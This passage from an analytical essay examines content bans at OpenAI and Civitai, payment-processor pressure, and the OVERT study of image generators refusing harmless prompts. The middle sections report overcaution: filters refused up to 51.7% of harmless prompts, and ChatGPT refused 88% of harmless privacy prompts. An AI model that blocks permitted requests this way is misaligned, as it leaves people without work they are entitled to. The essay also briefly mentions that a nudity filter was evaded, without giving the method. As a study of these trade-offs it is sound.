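OpenAI's engineers had built the models to avoid sexual material, and they also found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When they trained on datasets with sexual content, the models also generated incest and bestiality scenarios, which The Next Web described as illegal and difficult to filter out. heise's account of the same newspaper report instead describes difficulty removing illegal content from the training data. Both problems may have occurred, since a model can learn such scenarios from examples that a filter missed or by combining things it learned separately. A story about siblings is ordinary, and in adult mode a story about sex would have been too. Under its existing ban, OpenAI could refuse sexual stories without working out how the characters were related.

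Better filters would not have resolved all the objections. OpenAI's advisers worried that erotic chats would encourage unhealthy emotional attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Some employees doubted that the feature served OpenAI's mission, and some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

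According to heise, criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive, but this account depends on the Financial Times' unnamed sources. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision. The case is therefore good evidence that a ban can have several reasons at once, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have released the feature if the filtering and age prediction had worked.

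### Civitai's ban on real people

Civitai tried a combination rule before it turned to a ban. In December 2023, its image generator began blocking prompts that combined the names of certain celebrities with sexual terms. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* found that the filter worked for two famous singers, but that the generator still made sexual images of other celebrities.

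Civitai used a different method to prevent sexual images of children. Whenever its software detected a mature theme in a prompt, it added a component that steered the model away from drawing children. This resembles the stricter thresholds that OpenAI used for Sora when it detected a minor, except that a mature theme triggered Civitai's safeguard. Civitai introduced the component on 5 December and had applied it to more than 1.4 million images by that evening.

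OctoML, which supplied Civitai's computing power, was not satisfied and imposed its own filter on sexually explicit images. A Civitai employee expected the filter to block harmless images too. OctoML later stopped doing business with Civitai. A service that wants a narrow rule may therefore have to accept a broad one from a supplier.

By early 2025, Civitai had a much more elaborate system. *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), the company's account of its moderation, describes text patterns covering 18,000 concepts and their variations. Civitai also used adapters to stop its models from generating certain combinations, a production use of the concept erasure discussed earlier. Combination rules can take a lot of work to maintain. At Civitai, each newly discovered gap needed a developer to write, review and release a fix, which took days.

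In March, Civitai added a vision-language model to check generated images, and its policy staff began using a tool that let them revise a rule and test it on hundreds of images without waiting for engineers. In April, Civitai needed new content categories to satisfy payment processors, and adding them took hours instead of the weeks the old system would have required.

Civitai's new rules that spring banned several kinds of sexual content, including depictions of incest, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The site also stopped people from earning money from depictions of real people and made these depictions harder to find. Its card processor still dropped the site, and from 23 May users could no longer buy memberships or the site's virtual currency by card, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported.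 LA Weekly attributed the processor's decision to discomfort with explicit AI-generated content.

On 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images based on real people, including images suitable for children. The ban covered fan art of a film character if it resembled the actor, such as Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and gave that week as the deadline.

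The demand from payment partners is the best-documented cause of the ban. The announcement also cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which had become law the same week, and the EU's AI Act. These laws may have made payment companies more cautious, but they can't explain why the ban was so broad. The US act covers intimate images, so it didn't require Civitai to delete an ordinary portrait of an actor. The EU's ban on systems that make nonconsensual intimate images was more than a year away. Engineering effort probably doesn't explain the ban either, because Civitai had just made its rules much easier to change.

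The processor that left had objected to explicit content, but Civitai banned depictions of real people instead, probably because adult content was the larger part of its business. The share of "not safe for work" images on the site rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. But Civitai's chief executive said in 2023 that less than 20% of the content was "PG-13 or above". If the Fraunhofer figures are closer to the truth, a ban on nudity would have removed most of what the site displayed.

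OpenAI allowed real people but banned nudity, while Civitai did the opposite. Each company apparently banned the part that mattered less to its business. Either ban addresses non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but they block different harmless requests. Civitai's ban was probably harder to enforce, because real people are harder to recognise than nudity.

Payment companies continued to influence Civitai after the ban. Civitai later launched Civitai Green, a version of its service without adult content, and Stripe handled the card payments. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* had earlier described Stripe as refusing all business from the adult industry. Civitai credited the arrangement to its moderation system, which let payment partners inspect its controls. Even so, the part of the service that regained ordinary card payments banned both real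 people and nudity.

### What a ban blocks

A blanket ban on nudity can stop an artist from drawing a figure study, a nurse from making a diagram for a breast examination, or a teacher from illustrating a sex education lesson. A ban on real people blocks most political satire, because readers need to recognise the politician. It also stops people from making pictures of themselves.

A provider can add exceptions for medicine or art, but it then has to judge the context as well as the nudity. A rule that permits nudity only in medical pictures is again a rule about a combination, and users who want other nude images will describe them as medical. Each exception therefore brings back some of the difficulty the ban was meant to avoid.

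Filters also block pictures that no rule forbids. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with prompts that sounded risky but described harmless pictures. A language model wrote most of them by rewriting harmless questions that contained alarming words as image requests. The researchers kept the prompts that another model often refused, and human checks confirmed that at least 92% of those labelled harmless were harmless. They also wrote a harmful version of each prompt for comparison.

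They tested five systems. Two used OpenAI's DALL·E 3, one through its programming interface (API) and the other through ChatGPT. The table gives the share of prompts refused in two of the nine categories. The privacy prompts concern sensitive information about individuals.

| System | Harmless sexual prompts | Harmful sexual prompts | Harmless privacy prompts | Harmful privacy prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
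| Imagen 3 | 68.0% | 100% | 36.0% | 58.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 62.0% | 99.5% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 36.5% | 100% | 88.0% | 93.0% |
| DALL·E 3 API | 34.0% | 98.5% | 7.5% | 55.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 7.5% | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |

Across all nine categories, the systems refused between 2.0% and 51.7% of harmless prompts. Systems that were better at avoiding harm generally refused more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.898. But the trade-off was steeper for some systems than others. On sexual content, the DALL·E 3 API refused about three fewer harmful prompts than Imagen 3 in a set of 200, and 68 fewer harmless ones. A better filter can therefore remove much of the overblocking with only a small loss of safety.

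ChatGPT came close to banning privacy prompts outright, refusing 93% of the harmful ones and 88% of the harmless ones. The API refused far fewer of both. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the two used the same filters with different settings, and that OpenAI made ChatGPT stricter because it served a broader public.

The researchers chose prompts that were likely to cause mistaken refusals, so ordinary users would have had far fewer than these rates suggest. The systems also date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may do better. But the harmless prompts were meant to produce pictures suitable for a general audience, so the rates mostly measure filters' mistakes. They leave out the nude studies and other adult pictures that a ban refuses on purpose, which users also lose.

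Some providers rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of refusing it. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite the harmless sexual prompts, ChatGPT's refusals fell from 36.5% to 7.0%. But only 66.2% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, so about a third would have produced a picture of something the user hadn't asked for.

### From bans to narrower rules

OpenAI has twice relaxed its limits on pictures of real people. When it introduced the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, it did not let users upload and edit photos with realistic faces. That September, it began to allow this if the person in the photo had consented. OpenAI said that better filters for sexual, political and violent content had reduced the risk of harmful deepfakes. It did not need to identify the person or verify consent, because a good nudity filter would block a sexual edit of anyone's photo.

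The second change came in March 2025 with a new image generator in ChatGPT. OpenAI had previously blocked images of famous people. It now allowed them unless the person opted out, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images*. The new generator could produce photorealistic pictures and transform uploaded ones, and OpenAI acknowledged in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that these abilities brought new risks. So OpenAI loosened its rule just as its product became more useful for making deepfakes.

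In her essay defending the change, Jang wrote that broad restrictions "always feel safest (and easiest!)", but that they also prevent jokes, ideas and uses that nobody at the company has thought of. Companies rarely count these losses. She argued that employees of AI companies shouldn't decide what other people may create, or which public figures are important enough to protect. An opt-out list leaves that choice to the people depicted. She also gave the example of swastikas, which can appear in educational pictures as well as propaganda.

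The argument is strongest when the user bears most of the risk, or when the harm is mild, as with an unflattering cartoon of a politician. It is weaker for sexual images, because the woman in the picture gets none of the benefit and may never have used the product. Jang did not apply the argument to such images, and OpenAI kept its ban on them. An opt-out also helps only people who know about it, so everyone else still depends on the nudity filters.

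Jang credited the change partly to "more precise technical levers" but gave no measurements. OpenAI's published tests of the new generator suggest that precision was still limited, since the full set of safeguards refused about one in seven permitted requests from people trying to get around it. The Decoder pointed out that xAI and other rivals had fewer restrictions, which could also have put pressure on OpenAI to relax its own.

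Six months later, OpenAI launched Sora 2 with a stricter rule that real people must opt in before their likenesses can be used. A company may have good enough filters for one kind of output and still prefer a broader restriction for another.

In both 2022 and 2025, OpenAI relaxed its limits on real people while keeping its ban on explicit content. To do this, it needed a better filter for harmful content, rather than one that could tell whether a sexual image showed a real person. This is evidence that a provider can safely drop one ban if it enforces the other well, but it is little evidence about permitting both parts. The remaining ban is also only as reliable as the nudity filter, which researchers evaded in October 2026.

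### Where refused users go

Users can look elsewhere for what one service refuses. After Civitai's ban, people uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That number is equal to about 15% of the 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai at the end of 2024, though the two counts may not cover the same models, and people may have put others elsewhere. Still, many of the removed models probably became harder to find, at least for a while. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* had predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the production of nonconsensual AI pornography, if only temporarily.

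Companies can switch suppliers too. When OctoML blocked explicit images in 2023, Civitai told its users within about a day that it had found a possible replacement and that adult content could soon return.

A ban on nudity may also push people who mean no harm to other services. Someone who wants erotic pictures of invented characters can't get them from OpenAI, and may choose a service that also has weaker protections for real people. Tracey Follows, a futurist, told Axios that the large companies' retreat would open the market to "less corporatized, more entrepreneurial players". If that happens, a ban could make one company's product safer but do much less to reduce the total number of nonconsensual images. The counts of moved models can't settle this, because nobody has measured how many such images people made before and after a ban.

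But the alternatives may come under the same pressure. Many of Civitai's users and model makers moved to a similar site, Tensor.Art, which announced restrictions on real celebrities in July 2025 under pressure from payment processors. That pressure works only on businesses that need to accept cards.
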